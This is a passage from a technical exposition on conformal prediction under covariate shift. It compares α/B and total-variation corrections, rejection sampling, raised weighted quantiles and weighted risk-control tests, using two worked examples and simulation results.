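Duchi's formula also shows that, for large m, the inflation shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The spread of coverage shrinks at the same rate, and no method can estimate the coverage of a fixed set at a faster rate. If the scores have a density, coverage also exceeds the nominal level by more than γ(a) with probability at most δ, so the sets are unlikely to be much larger than necessary.

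### Two corrections for shift that leave the sample unweighted

The exact binomial bound does not protect against covariate shift. Park and colleagues applied the method that assumes no shift, with a permitted miscoverage of 10%. When the data shifted from a mixture of image styles to infographics alone, the prediction sets missed 36.3% of labels.

The simplest remedy is to keep the method and calibrate the source to a stricter level, chosen so that the target miscoverage cannot exceed α. One way to do so uses the ratio bound B. Since w never exceeds B,

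L_Q(C) = E_P[ w(X) · 1{Y ∉ C(X)} ] ≤ B · E_P[ 1{Y ∉ C(X)} ] = B · L_P(C).

A set with source miscoverage of at most α/B therefore has target miscoverage of at most α. The user runs the binomial method on the source scores with α/B in place of α, and the confidence stays at 1 − δ.

The alternative uses the total variation distance between source and target, written TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Missing the label is an event, so

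L_Q(C) ≤ L_P(C) + TV.

The user calibrates on source data at level α − TV, if this is positive. Under covariate shift, TV is the source average of max(w − 1, 0). Pournaderi proves a more general theorem for estimated ratios. Setting the estimate to one everywhere in that theorem gives a correction of this kind.

Both corrections need one number about the shift, not the ratio at each calibration example. The total variation bound also holds when the target contains inputs that the source never produces, and when the distribution of labels given inputs changes, provided that in the latter case TV is the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. But the user has to know TV or an upper bound on it, and unlabelled inputs provide no information about changes in the labels given the inputs.

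The two corrections behave very differently on the running examples. For δ = 5%:

| Example | Correction | Source level | Smallest m | Errors permitted among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (α = 10%, B = 10) | α/B | 1% | 299 | 83 |
| A (TV = 0.9) | α − TV | below zero | none | none |
| B (α = 5%, B = 20.99) | α/B | 0.24% | 1,257 | 15 |
| B (TV ≈ 0.01) | α − TV | 4.0% | 74 | 367 |

In Example A, night images have probability 0.1 under the source and 1 under the target, so TV is 0.9 and the total variation correction is useless. The α/B correction works, but it is conservative. With 1,000 calibration images it permits four errors, and the sets miss about 0.5% of source labels on average. If the model is equally reliable by day and by night, they also miss about 0.5% of night labels, a twentieth of what the user would accept. Even if every miss occurs at night, they miss only about 5% of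 night labels on average.

In Example A, however, the level α/B cannot be relaxed without information about where the misses fall. If every miss occurred at night, a source miscoverage of 1% would already produce the full 10% miscoverage allowed on the target. The scores and weights of the calibration examples contain information about where the misses fall, but this correction does not use it.

In Example B, the α/B correction is stricter than even the worst case requires, because it treats every miss as if it came from the subgroup. With 10,000 calibration examples, the sets miss about 0.16% of source labels on average. A set with that miss rate that missed the whole subgroup would have a target miscoverage of 1.2%, against a permitted 5%. The total variation correction is close to the best possible here. It calibrates to a source miscoverage of 4.00%, and allowing exactly for the worst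 arrangement of misses would give 4.04%.

In general, the total variation correction is the less conservative of the two when α − TV > α/B, which rearranges to

TV < α(1 − 1/B).

A shift with ratio bound B can have a total variation distance of at most 1 − 1/B, so the total variation correction is better only when the distance is less than α times that maximum. The correction therefore suits shifts that affect a small part of the population, however strongly. Example A reaches the maximum, so α/B is better there for any α below 100%.

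### How large the α/B sets became in practice

Park and colleagues tested the α/B correction as a baseline on nine shifts, with α = 10% and δ = 10⁻⁵. It never exceeded the permitted error, but on four shifts it returned every label for every image (all 345 labels for the shifts to clip art and infographics, and all 1,000 for both ImageNet shifts).

On the other shifts the sets were informative, but often much larger than they needed to be:

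| Target images | Uncorrected: labels per set | Uncorrected: error | α/B: labels per set | α/B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All styles (no shift) | 10.5 | 9.4% | 10.7 | 9.3% |
| Quickdraw | 5.9 | 6.9% | 23.8 | 2.1% |
| Real photographs | 8.7 | 7.9% | 47.8 | 3.2% |
| Painting | 15.4 | 15.9% | 125.4 | 2.5% |
| Sketch | 13.1 | 14.2% | 141.7 | 2.0% |

For Quickdraw drawings and real photographs, the uncorrected sets already had an average error below 10%, because the model does comparatively well on these images. The correction still made the sets four to five and a half times larger, because it depends on B, not on how the model performs on the target.

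The minimum sample size may be one reason why the sets contained every label. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the α/B method has to return all labels once B exceeds about 434 for 50,000 calibration examples, or about 174 for the 20,000 used for ImageNet. Park and colleagues had to estimate B from data and used a cautious upper estimate, so their bound could be far above the largest true ratio.

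## Rejection sampling: turning source data into target data

A user who knows the likelihood ratio of each calibration example can do better than the α/B correction. Park and colleagues use these ratios in rejection sampling, a technique they credit to von Neumann (1951) in their poster, to select a smaller sample with the same distribution as labelled target data. The exact binomial threshold then applies to that sample unchanged.

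### The algorithm

Suppose the user knows w and a number B that w never exceeds.

1. For each calibration example, draw a random number U_i between 0 and 1, independently of the data and of the other draws.
2. Keep the example if U_i ≤ w(X_i)/B, and discard it otherwise.
3. Apply the binomial rule to the N examples that remain, with N in place of m.

Step 2 amounts to tossing a biased coin for each example. An input with the maximum ratio B always stays, and an input with half that ratio stays half the time.

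To see why the kept examples count as target data, take any set A of input–label pairs. The probability that an example falls in A and stays is

Pr( kept and (X, Y) ∈ A ) = E_P[ (w(X)/B) · 1{(X, Y) ∈ A} ] = Q(A)/B.

The last step is the same reweighting identity that connects source and target averages. If A contains all pairs, this gives Pr(kept) = 1/B. Dividing the one by the other,

Pr( (X, Y) ∈ A, given kept ) = Q(A),

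so a kept example has exactly the target distribution. Each example has its own coin, so what happens to one says nothing about the others. Given that N = n, the kept examples are therefore n independent draws from Q.

The sample size N is random, but this does no harm. For each n, the binomial rule fails with probability at most δ, so

Pr( L_Q(C) > α ) = Σ_n Pr(N = n) · Pr( L_Q(C) > α, given N = n ) ≤ δ.

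If N is too small, the set contains every label and cannot fail.

The coin tosses depend on the inputs but not on the labels, so a user with plenty of unlabelled source inputs can toss the coins first and label only the accepted inputs. A larger B then requires more unlabelled inputs, but not more labels, to get the same number of accepted examples.

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, had already derived bounds for learning with rejection sampling under covariate shift, and cited earlier uses of the method. They studied how to train a classifier, whereas Park and colleagues use the kept examples only to choose a threshold. Ben-David and colleagues had shown that some learning problems under covariate shift are intractable even if no ratio exceeds 2. Pagnoni and colleagues replied that the problem behind this result is already intractable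 without a shift. Rejection sampling supports their view when the ratio is known, because with B = 2 it keeps about half the examples, and learning from these is an ordinary problem without a shift.

### What B does

Each example is kept with probability 1/B, so N averages m/B. Setting B above the true maximum preserves the guarantee but discards more examples than necessary. In Example A, the true maximum is 10, so about 100 of the 1,000 calibration images are kept with B = 10, and about 50 with B = 20. At α = 10% and δ = 5%, the binomial rule allows four errors among 100 examples but only one among 50.

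If B is too small, the guarantee breaks because w/B exceeds one for some inputs, and an example can't be kept with probability above one. Suppose B = 5 in Example B, where the ratio in the subgroup is 20.99. Subgroup members always stay, and other examples stay with probability 0.99/5, or about 20%. The subgroup then makes up about 0.25% of the kept sample, compared with 1.05% of the target. The binomial bound still holds, but for a population with too few subgroup members, so the true target miscoverage could be 0.8 percentage points above α. A user can also accept this error deliberately, as a form of clipping, and subtract it from α.

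In Example A, setting B = 5 would give the same sample as B = 10, because every night image would still be kept and every day image rejected.

The user needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor, provided they know its maximum on the same scale. Suppose they know r(x) = c · w(x), where c is unknown, and that r never exceeds M. Keeping examples with probability r(x)/M is the same as using w with B = M/c. In Example A, the user can set r to 1 at night and 0 by day without knowing what share of the source images were taken at night. They cannot predict N, but they observe it after tossing the coins, and the guarantee holds for every value of N.

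Using the largest ratio in the calibration sample as B is risky because, as Pournaderi notes, an observed maximum is not a certified upper bound. In Example B, with 1,000 calibration examples, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains nobody from the subgroup. The largest observed ratio is then 0.99, so the user sets B = 0.99, keeps every example and ignores the shift.

### Example A: only night images remain

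With B = 10, the acceptance probability is 1 for a night image and 0 for a day image, so the procedure keeps all the night images and applies the binomial rule to them. Because the selection isn't random, two analysts with the same data would get the same prediction sets.

For m = 1,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%, about 100 images remain, and the sets may miss at most four of their labels. If all 1,000 images had come from the target, the limit would have been 84. The permitted error rate on the calibration data falls from 8.4% to 4% because a smaller sample requires a wider safety margin. On average over calibration samples, the sets miss about 5% of night labels, half the 10% the user would accept. The number of night images that remain also varies, and the rule permits three errors if there are 80 and six if there are 120.

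The α/B correction also permits four errors here. It compares the error count with a binomial distribution for m examples at error rate α/B, while rejection sampling uses one for m/B examples at error rate α. Both distributions have mean mα/B, and they are nearly the same when that mean is small compared with the m/B examples kept. But the α/B correction counts errors on all images, while rejection sampling counts only errors on night images. So if the model is equally reliable by day and by night, the rejection-sampling sets miss about ten times as many night labels as the α/B sets.

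### Example B: a small subgroup uses up the sample

In Example B, rejection sampling keeps every subgroup member and keeps each non-member with probability 0.99/20.99, or 4.7%. With m = 2,000, the source sample contains one subgroup member on average. To make that member 1.05% of the kept sample, the procedure has to discard about 1,900 non-members, which leaves about 95 examples.

At α = δ = 5%, the sets may miss one label among 95 kept examples, compared with 83 among 2,000 examples without shift. The rule permits that one error only if at least 93 examples remain. In about 39% of draws fewer remain, so no errors are allowed and the threshold is the largest kept score.

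If fewer than 59 examples remain, no threshold satisfies the rule and the user gets the set of all labels. For an average of 59 to remain, the calibration sample must contain about 1,240 examples, and almost half of all draws will still leave fewer than 59.

| Calibration examples, m | Kept on average | Chance of getting the set of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48 | 94% |
| 1,240 | 59 | 48% |
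| 1,650 | 79 | 0.8% |
| 2,000 | 95 | about 2 in 100,000 |

A smaller δ makes useless draws more frequent. At δ = 1%, at least 90 examples must remain, and 27% of Pournaderi's simulated draws for this shift at m = 2,000 returned every label.

Rejection sampling performs poorly in Example B because its acceptance probabilities depend on the maximum ratio, B, however rare that ratio is. Unlike the total variation correction, it therefore does not benefit from the shift affecting few people.

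### How much the coin tosses matter

Pournaderi objects that two analysts with the same calibration data generally get different prediction sets. The PAC guarantee still holds, because δ covers both the data and the coin tosses, as the theorem on the poster by Park and colleagues makes explicit. But it limits only the probability of failure over both sources of chance together. It would allow, for instance, a procedure whose coin tosses produce a bad prediction set half the time on one calibration sample in ten and never on the others.

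Pournaderi measured the effect by running the procedure 300 times on the same calibration sample, with new coin tosses each time. He did this for two samples of 5,000 examples under each of three shifts, at α = δ = 5%. The smooth shift makes inputs gradually more frequent in one direction. The normal shift moves the mean of a normally distributed input by about one standard deviation.

| Shift | Kept on average | Coverage over 300 reruns: first sample | Coverage over 300 reruns: second sample | Widest set divided by narrowest, in each sample |
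|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, B ≈ 4 | 1,230 | 94.4–96.9% | 95.1–96.4% | 1.14 and 1.07 |
| Example B, B ≈ 21 | 240 | 93.3–98.8% | 93.5–99.3% | 1.51 and 1.65 |
| Normal, B ≈ 33 | 150 | 92.7–99.6% | 94.1–99.5% | 1.86 and 1.69 |

These are the extremes of 300 runs, so they are further apart than two analysts' results would typically be. In Example B, the middle half of the reruns spanned 1.3 percentage points of coverage. For a user who cares about set size, that is still a lot of variation from a source unrelated to the data.

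Pournaderi concludes that the coins contribute as much variability as the data. A short calculation suggests that their share depends on the shift and is often larger. With m/B kept examples, the coverage has a variance of roughly Bα(1 − α)/m in large samples. Now hold the data fixed and average over the coin tosses. Each example then counts in proportion to w(X_i)/B, exactly as it does in a weighted quantile. The data therefore contribute the variance of the weighted quantile, which is K²α(1 − α)/m if the ratio is unrelated to the misses, and the coins contribute the rest:

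share of the variance due to the coins ≈ 1 − K²/B.

In Example A, K² equals B and the coins' share of the variance is zero, as it should be. For the smooth shift, K² is about 2.1 and the coins account for roughly half of the variance, in line with Pournaderi's conclusion. K² is only 1.2 for Example B and 2.6 for the normal shift, and the coins account for more than 90% of the variance in both. The data contribute a larger share if the misses concentrate where the ratio is high. In the most extreme case for Example B, where the sets miss the whole subgroup, the coins still account for about three quarters of the variance.

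The extra randomness also shows up in how coverage varies across calibration samples. For a subgroup that made up 0.1% of the source and about 2% of the target, Pournaderi found that the standard deviation of coverage was 1.35 percentage points at m = 2,000, 1.16 at 5,000 and 0.61 at 20,000. At the two smaller sizes, coverage ranged from below 95% to above 99%. Some users therefore got sets that fell slightly short of the target coverage, while others got sets much larger than necessary.

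The failure rate stayed within the permitted 5%, ranging from 2.7% to 4.7% in the smooth-shift simulations and from 2.4% to 4.3% on the four public datasets. Rates this close to δ suggest that the bound is efficient, because a method that almost never fails is using larger sets than the guarantee requires. Rejection sampling loses efficiency because it discards data rather than because it relies on a loose inequality.

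The objection about randomness also applies to most uses of split conformal methods, because users already divide their labelled data at random into a training part and a calibration part, and two analysts who divide it differently get different sets. A user can make the coin tosses reproducible by fixing the random seed before looking at the scores. Anyone with the same data and seed then gets the same sets, and the guarantee is unaffected, but the user may still have fixed an unlucky seed.

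### Repeating the draw

Fixing the seed in advance matters because a user who can rerun the rejection sampling may be tempted to keep the draw with the smallest sets. Choosing a draw this way breaks the guarantee, because the smallest sets come from the lowest threshold and so have the lowest coverage. In Pournaderi's experiment, the lowest coverage among the 300 reruns was below 95% for five of the six calibration samples.

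If the user plans R draws and runs each at confidence 1 − δ/R, all R are simultaneously valid with probability at least 1 − δ. The user may then choose among them by any rule, such as taking the one with the smallest sets. However, the stricter confidence level permits fewer errors in each draw, which reduces or reverses the gain from choosing.

Taking the median threshold is a better use of repeated draws. Let q again be the smallest threshold with target miscoverage of at most α, so that a draw fails exactly when its threshold is below q. With an odd number of draws, the median fails only if more than half of the draws fail. Each draw fails with probability at most δ, so the expected fraction of failed draws is at most δ, even though the draws share the same calibration data. By Markov's inequality,

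Pr( median threshold < q ) ≤ Pr( more than half of the draws fail ) ≤ 2δ.

Running each draw at δ/2 therefore restores the original guarantee. With many draws, the median hardly depends on the coin flips, so two analysts would get nearly the same sets. Halving δ makes the procedure only modestly stricter. In Example B with m = 5,000, about 238 examples remain in each draw, and the permitted number of errors falls from six to five.

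The same argument does not work for the mean of the thresholds. A few very low thresholds can pull the mean below q even when almost every draw succeeds, and a single draw with too few examples has an infinite threshold, which makes the mean infinite.

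## Importance weighting: raised quantiles and weighted tests

When B is large, rejection sampling discards most of the calibration sample. The alternative is to keep every example and weight it by its likelihood ratio, as the weighted quantile does. The coverage from that quantile falls below the target for about half of all calibration samples, so the user has to raise the quantile. The user cannot calculate how far with the exact binomial rule, which works only when every miss counts equally. The methods below use inequalities for weighted sums instead, and all assume that the user knows w at every calibration input.

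Let w_i = w(X_i), let F̂(t) be the share of the total calibration weight on scores up to t, and let F_Q(t) be the coverage under the target distribution at threshold t. The weighted quantile at level β is the smallest t with F̂(t) ≥ β.

### Bounding the error at every threshold at once

Pournaderi and Xiang, whose paper has since appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, bounded the gap between F̂ and F_Q at all thresholds simultaneously. If F̂ is nowhere more than ε above F_Q, a threshold that covers 90% of the calibration weight covers at least 90% − ε of the target, whichever threshold it is. Without a shift, the classical Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds this gap by a multiple of 1/√m. Pournaderi and Xiang proved a weighted version. If w never exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

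L_Q(C_D) ≤ α + B·√(2 ln(4/δ)/m) + 2C·√(B/m).

Here C is a universal constant, the same for every data distribution and every shift. It comes from a general theorem about empirical processes, and nobody has worked out its value for this bound. The result therefore shows that the shortfall shrinks like 1/√m, but users cannot compute from it how far to raise the quantile. Knowing C would not help much in Example B, because even with C = 0, the middle term stays above 5% until the sample has about 1.5 million examples.

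The bound is loose because it controls every threshold, although the user deploys only one, and because it treats the numerator and denominator of F̂ separately, although their errors partly cancel. Pournaderi later analyzed the two together and obtained a weighted DKW inequality whose main terms depend on K and the variance instead of B, but it still contains an unspecified constant.

Bounds over all thresholds remain useful for full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, which retrain the model many times instead of setting calibration data aside. Their thresholds are not quantiles of one fixed set of scores, so the simpler argument below does not apply.

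### One fixed quantile is enough

Pournaderi found that split conformal sets need a bound at only one threshold. The proof extends the fixed-quantile argument for the binomial rule to weighted examples.

Let β = 1 − α + γ be the raised level, and let q again be the smallest threshold whose target miscoverage is at most α.

1. Suppose the deployed set misses more than a fraction α of target labels. Its threshold τ is then below q.
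2. By the definition of the weighted quantile, scores up to τ carry at least a share β of the calibration weight. All of these scores are below q, so Σ w_i 1{S_i < q} ≥ β Σ w_i.
3. Moving everything to one side gives Σ w_i (1{S_i < q} − β) ≥ 0.
4. Call each term of this sum U_i. By the reweighting identity, its mean over the source is the target probability of a score below q, minus β. That probability is at most 1 − α, so the mean of U_i is at most −γ.

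The set can therefore fail only if the average of m independent terms is at least zero, even though its expected value is at most −γ. Since q does not depend on the sample, a single inequality bounds the probability of this. The total weight Σ w_i, a separate source of error in the DKW approach, becomes part of the sum in step 3.

Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range of U_i. A covered example contributes (1 − β)w_i and a missed one −βw_i, so all values lie in an interval of length B, and

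Pr( L_Q(C_D) > α ) ≤ exp(−2mγ²/B²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives γ = B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). With B = 1, this is Vovk's formula for unshifted data. The sample size required for a given γ grows as B², so multiplying B by ten multiplies the required sample by a hundred. For α = δ = 5%, Example B would need about 264,000 calibration examples before γ fell below α.

### How much weight the misses can carry

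Bernstein's inequality gives a smaller γ because it uses the variance of U_i. Apart from small corrections for the raised level, the mean of U_i² is

α²K² + (1 − 2α) · E_Q( w; S ≥ q ),

which is the same expression that determines the spread of the weighted quantile's coverage in large samples. The user can compute K² from w and the distribution of source inputs. The other expectation depends on which inputs the model gets wrong, and the user does not know this in advance.

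They do know that the misses make up about a fraction α of the target. In the worst case, all of them fall where w is largest. The expectation then equals α times the tail mean of the ratio, the average of w over the fraction α of the target population where w is largest. Pournaderi writes this product as Λ(α) and obtains the variance term

σ² = α²K² + (1 − 2α)Λ(α).

A user who knows only B can replace K² with B and Λ(α) with αB. Then σ² takes its maximum value, α(1 − α)B, and Example A reaches this maximum.

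B also matters through the size of individual terms, but less than one might expect. The proof has to rule out an unusually high sum, and only covered examples raise the sum, each by at most (1 − β)B, which is less than αB (only 1.05 in Example B). A missed example with a very large ratio lowers the sum by nearly B, which raises the threshold and makes the set safer.

Bernstein's inequality then gives

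Pr( L_Q(C_D) > α ) ≤ exp( −mγ² / [ 2α²K² + 2(1 − 2α + 2γ)Λ(α) + ⅔(αB + γ)γ ] ).

Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for γ, with L = ln(1/δ), M = m − ⅔L and b = 4Λ(α) + ⅔αB,

γ = [ Lb + √( L²b² + 8MLσ² ) ] / (2M).

For large m this is close to √(2Lσ²/m). The formula holds for α up to 50% and requires m > ⅔L, which is only two examples at δ = 5%.

### The raised weighted quantile

The procedure has three steps:

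1. Compute γ from m, α, δ, B, K² and Λ(α).
2. If γ ≥ α, return all labels, because the raised level would be 100% or more.
3. Otherwise, set τ to the weighted quantile at level 1 − α + γ and return every label with a score of at most τ.

The guarantee also holds for Tibshirani and colleagues' original method at the same raised level, because placing the test input's weight at infinity can only raise the threshold. Unlike rejection sampling, the procedure uses no random draws.

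In Example B, 1.05% of the target has ratio 20.99 and the rest has ratio 0.99. Therefore

K² = 0.0105 × 20.99 + 0.9895 × 0.99 = 1.20.

For α = 5%, the worst-case misses consist of the whole subgroup and another 3.95% of the target:

Λ(α) = 0.0105 × 20.99 + 0.0395 × 0.99 = 0.26.

The tail mean is 0.26/0.05, or about 5.2, and the variance term is 0.0025 × 1.20 + 0.9 × 0.26 = 0.24. Someone who knew only B would have to use 1.0 instead. The table gives the inflation for δ = 5%, in percentage points. The "Bernstein, B only" column uses a simpler, looser bound that Pournaderi states in terms of B alone. If the inflation is 5 points or more, the prediction set contains every label.

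| Calibration examples | Hoeffding, B only | Bernstein, B only | Bernstein, with K² and the tail mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 115 | 37 | 5.9 |
| 2,000 | 57 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 36 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 20,000 | 18 | 2.2 | 0.85 |

At m = 2,000, the user uses the 97.8% weighted quantile. The calibration sample contains one subgroup member on average. If it contains exactly one and the sets cover that member, they can miss at most 44 of the other examples. If the sets miss that member, they can miss at most 23 others, because the member counts as much as 21 ordinary examples.

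The need for such a large inflation is clearest for a model that always fails on the subgroup. With 2,000 examples, 37% of calibration samples contain no subgroup members, so all their examples have equal weight. In those cases, prediction sets built with the uncorrected quantile miss about 5% of ordinary inputs and the entire subgroup, or 6.0% of the target in total. At the raised level, they miss about 2.2% of ordinary inputs and 3.2% of the target in total.

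If the misses were unrelated to w, an inflation of about 0.9 points would be enough at m = 2,000, by a normal approximation. Allowing for the worst arrangement of misses raises this to 1.8 points. The remaining point comes from using an inequality that holds for every distribution and every m. Pournaderi removes part of this excess with a sharper inequality due to Bentkus, which compares the weighted sum with a binomial distribution. In his simulations with rare, heavily weighted inputs, it reduced γ by 9% to 12% wherever both versions gave usable sets. It also requires one more quantity, the value of w at the boundary of the fraction α where w is largest.

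In Example A, the raised quantile does worse than rejection sampling. With m = 1,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%, γ is 8.1 percentage points. Among 100 night images, the raised quantile allows the sets to miss one label, while the binomial rule allows four. Both methods use the same images here, so the whole difference comes from using Bernstein's inequality instead of the binomial distribution.

The same argument in the other direction gives a lower bound on the miscoverage, which a user can use to check that the sets are not far too large. Almost the full value of B enters this bound, because one missed example with a large weight can raise the threshold a lot. In Example B with 20,000 examples and continuous scores, the two bounds put the miscoverage between 3.2% and 5% with probability at least 90%. With 2,000 examples, the lower bound is zero.

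### What the user has to know about the shift

Rejection sampling needs the value of w at each calibration input and an upper bound on w. The raised quantile also needs K² and Λ(α), which are averages over the source population, so computing them requires knowing the distribution of source inputs as well as w.

Computing the weighted quantile requires the ratio w only up to a constant factor, but γ depends on B, K² and Λ(α) for the correctly scaled ratio. In Example A, the user therefore has to know the share of source images taken at night, or a lower bound on it. Rejection sampling does not require this information.

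Unlabelled source inputs can supply upper bounds on K² and Λ(α). K² is the source average of w², so an ordinary confidence bound for a mean will do. For Λ(α), Pournaderi uses the fact that for any number s ≥ 0,

Λ(α) ≤ αs + E_P[ w · max(w − s, 0) ],

with equality if s is the value of w at the boundary of the top fraction α. In Example B, s = 0.99 gives 0.0495 + 0.2099, which is the 0.26 found above. The user chooses s on one half of the unlabelled sample and computes the confidence bounds on the other half. They reserve a small part δ′ of the failure probability for these bounds and compute γ with δ − δ′.

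This takes much more unlabelled data when large ratios are rare. In Example B, half of a 10,000-input sample contains 2.5 subgroup members on average, and the bound on the tail mean is no better than B. If a fifth of δ goes to the confidence bounds and the user has 20,000 calibration examples, a typical sample of 10,000 unlabelled inputs gives an inflation of about 1.8 points. The inflation falls to about 1.3 points with 100,000 inputs and about 1.0 with a million. It would be 0.85 if the user knew the averages exactly.

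However, unlabelled data cannot certify B. If a user can bound K² but not B, Pournaderi gives a cruder result based on Chebyshev's inequality, γ = K/√(mδ). For Example B with 20,000 examples, γ is 3.5 points. It also grows quickly as δ shrinks, because it is proportional to 1/√δ instead of √ln(1/δ).

Both of Pournaderi's single-author papers are preprints. The central proof of the raised quantile is at least short enough to check by hand.

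### Normal and bootstrap inflations

A user willing to accept an approximate guarantee can raise the quantile by much less. In the later of his two papers, Pournaderi proves that √m·(F̂ − F_Q) converges to a Gaussian process, a random curve whose values are jointly normal, whenever K² is finite. B plays no part in this limit. At a single level the inflation is roughly

γ ≈ z · σ̂/√m,

where z is the normal quantile for confidence 1 − δ (1.645 for δ = 5%) and σ̂² estimates the variance from the calibration scores and weights. The estimate uses the misses where they actually fall, so the user does not pay for the worst arrangement. In Example B with 2,000 examples and misses unrelated to w, the inflation would be about 0.9 points instead of 2.8.

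The bootstrap replaces the normal formula with simulation. The user draws examples from the calibration sample with replacement, keeping each score with its weight, and recomputes F̂. Repeating this many times shows how much F̂ varies from sample to sample, and the inflation is a high percentile of the upward errors. Another version keeps the original sample and multiplies each example's contribution by a random number.

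Because the limit describes the whole curve, the same simulation can produce an inflation that is valid at many levels at once. The user records the largest error over the levels of interest in each resample, then takes a percentile of these maxima. They can then compare the 80%, 90% and 95% sets before choosing one to deploy, which the single-level guarantee does not allow. For bounded ratios, Pournaderi also bounds the approximation error in the probability, which shrinks like 1/√m at one level and roughly like m^(−1/4) for the maximum over a grid of levels.

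These inflations are exact only in the limit, and they can be misleading with finite samples, as Example B shows. Suppose the model always fails on the subgroup and m = 2,000. In the 37% of samples without subgroup members, the scores and weights look exactly like unshifted data, and resampling cannot produce a subgroup member. The estimated inflation is then about 0.8 points, and the sets miss around 5.2% of the target. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of these samples fail, so the overall failure rate is at least 25%, five times the permitted 5%. With 20,000 examples, the probability of a sample without subgroup members falls to about 1 in 22,000.

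The later paper also shows that the weighted quantile does not always make the best use of a known ratio. In a sample of 10,000 from Example B, the number of subgroup members averages five but could easily be two or nine, and the weighted quantile does not correct for this variation. But a user who knows w also knows that the subgroup makes up 1.05% of the target. Pournaderi derives a correction that uses the requirement that w average one over the source. It reduces the variance by the square of the target covariance between w and whether the set covers the label, divided by the source variance of w.

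If misses are unrelated to w, the correction does not reduce the variance. If the model always fails on the subgroup, the variance term in Example B falls from 0.24 to about 0.04, and the standard deviation of coverage at m = 10,000 falls from 0.49 to 0.19 percentage points. However, the corrected threshold loses the exact marginal guarantee at finite m. The user also has to estimate the correction from the calibration sample, so it cannot help when that sample contains no subgroup members.

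### Testing one threshold after another

The user can treat each threshold as a claim to be tested instead of raising a quantile. This approach grew out of risk-controlling prediction sets, which Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021 to bound, with high probability, the average of losses other than miscoverage. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues then generalized it into the learn then test framework. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) adapted that framework to shifted inputs.

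Let ℓ(λ) be the loss on an example when the threshold is λ. For miscoverage it is 1 if the set misses the label and 0 otherwise. The target risk is the source average of w·ℓ(λ), so the user can test it on source data:

1. Fix a grid of thresholds before looking at the calibration sample, and start with the largest, which gives the largest sets.
2. Test the hypothesis that the mean of w·ℓ(λ) exceeds α. A p-value of at most δ rejects this hypothesis and so certifies the threshold.
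3. If the test rejects, move to the next smaller threshold. At the first failure to reject, stop.
4. Return the last certified threshold, or all labels if there is none.

Testing 1,000 thresholds this way does not require dividing δ by 1,000. The procedure can certify a threshold whose risk is above α only if it certifies the first such threshold in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. Like the fixed quantile q, that first threshold depends on the population and the grid but not on the sample.

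The loss can be any bounded quantity, such as the fraction of an image's objects that the set leaves out or, in medical segmentation, the fraction of a tumour's pixels outside the marked region. The user can also control several risks together by requiring all their tests to reject before moving on. The raised quantile allows neither, because its proof relies on each example being either covered or missed.

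### Three kinds of p-value

Any valid test for the mean of a variable between 0 and B works. Let R̂ be the average of w_i ℓ_i(λ) over the calibration sample.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus test divides each weighted loss by B, so that the losses lie between 0 and 1, and tests whether their mean exceeds α/B. Its p-value is the smaller of two bounds on the probability of an average as low as the one observed. The first is a refined form of Hoeffding's inequality, and the second is e ≈ 2.72 times a binomial probability, with mR̂/B, rounded up, as the number of errors. Without the factor e, the second bound would resemble the α/B correction, except that a miss at an input with a small ratio counts as only a fraction of an error.

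The empirical Bernstein test estimates the standard deviation σ̂ of the weighted loss from the sample and certifies a threshold if

R̂ + σ̂·√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)) ≤ α.

The last term protects against heavy losses that are absent from the sample by chance, since their absence would make both R̂ and σ̂ too small. For Example B with 2,000 examples and δ = 5%, this term is 9 percentage points. The test therefore returns all labels until m reaches about 3,600, even if the set misses nothing.

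Almeida and colleagues prefer a third p-value, which comes from a betting method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. Imagine someone who starts with one unit of money and bets, example after example, that the risk is below α. After each example, their capital is multiplied by

1 + ν(α − w_i ℓ_i),

where they choose the stake ν using earlier examples only. If the risk is actually above α, the bets are unfavourable, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Reaching 20 units is therefore enough to certify the threshold at δ = 5%. Since the stakes adapt as the data come in, the p-value depends on the order of the calibration examples.

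The capital must never become negative, so the stake ν can be at most 1/(B − α). In Example B, each covered example then increases the capital by at most 0.24%, and reaching 20 takes at least 1,257 examples, the same number that the α/B correction needs to permit zero errors. At the maximum stake, a missed ordinary example reduces the capital by 4.5%, and a missed subgroup member reduces it to zero.

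Betting has an advantage for a user who is still collecting labels, because the bound on the capital holds at every stage. For a given threshold, they can stop as soon as the capital reaches 1/δ. The other tests and the raised quantile are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves that recalibrating indefinitely with a fixed-sample margin like these makes the risk exceed α infinitely often. An appendix gives a fixed-sample bound for importance-weighted risks under covariate shift.

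### Where the ratio bound still matters

The raised quantile and the weighted tests both use every calibration example and require a known bound B, but they differ in how much B matters. The table shows how many labels the sets may miss at δ = 5%, with α = 10% in Example A and α = 5% in Example B. The figures for Example B are for a sample with one subgroup member, which the sets cover.

| Method | Example A: misses among about 100 night images (m = 1,000) | Example B: misses among ordinary examples (m = 2,000) |
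|---|---|---|
| Raised quantile, Bernstein | 1 | 44 |
| Weighted test, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 3 | 12 |
| Weighted test, empirical Bernstein | 0 | none (all labels returned) |

The Hoeffding–Bentkus test uses only the range and the average of the weighted loss, so it must remain valid for the most variable loss with that average, which takes only the values 0 and B. In Example A, the weighted loss takes only these two values, and the test permits nearly as many errors as the exact binomial rule. In Example B, most weighted losses are 0 or 0.99, and the test is far too conservative. It also cannot certify any threshold that misses the subgroup member, whereas the raised quantile can.

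The betting p-value might do better. With a constant stake just below the limit, it would allow about 36 ordinary misses in Example B, again only if the sets cover the subgroup member. Pournaderi did not include the betting p-value in his comparison, so his finding that the raised quantile gives narrower sets when some inputs are rare and heavily weighted applies only to the other two p-values.

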